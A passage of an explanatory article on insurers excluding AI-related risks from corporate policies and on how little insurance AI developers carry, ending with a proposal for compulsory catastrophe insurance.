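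Insurers are preparing to stop covering some AI risks. On 23 April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions during the year. One, W.R. Berkley, proposed to refuse any claim that involved "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used. CSIS reproduces an analysis of 14 AI risks under eight kinds of corporate insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. That count overstates the gap, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a particular risk and would not expect its employment insurance to pay for a patent dispute.

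AI companies have nevertheless kept growing. Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in the quarter after the report appeared. This is weak evidence against CSIS's claim, because most of the exclusions had not yet taken effect. The regulators allowed insurers to exclude AI when policies come up for renewal, but did not require it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Most existing policies still cover AI, and a few specialist insurers sell explicit AI cover, up to $25–50 million per customer. If exclusions become normal in 2027, businesses may grow more cautious about AI, especially small ones that could not survive a large lawsuit.

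AI developers are a better test, because they already operate with far less insurance than they might need. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, while claims against it run into billions. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. German nuclear plants similarly ran for decades with €2.5 billion of guaranteed cover against a possible loss in the trillions.

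Lack of insurance stopped the tankers because the ports would not admit uninsured ships. No law requires American AI developers to insure against catastrophe, and their customers rarely insist on it because they have few other companies to buy from. The compulsory insurance that Weil and Trout propose would put developers in the same position as the tankers.
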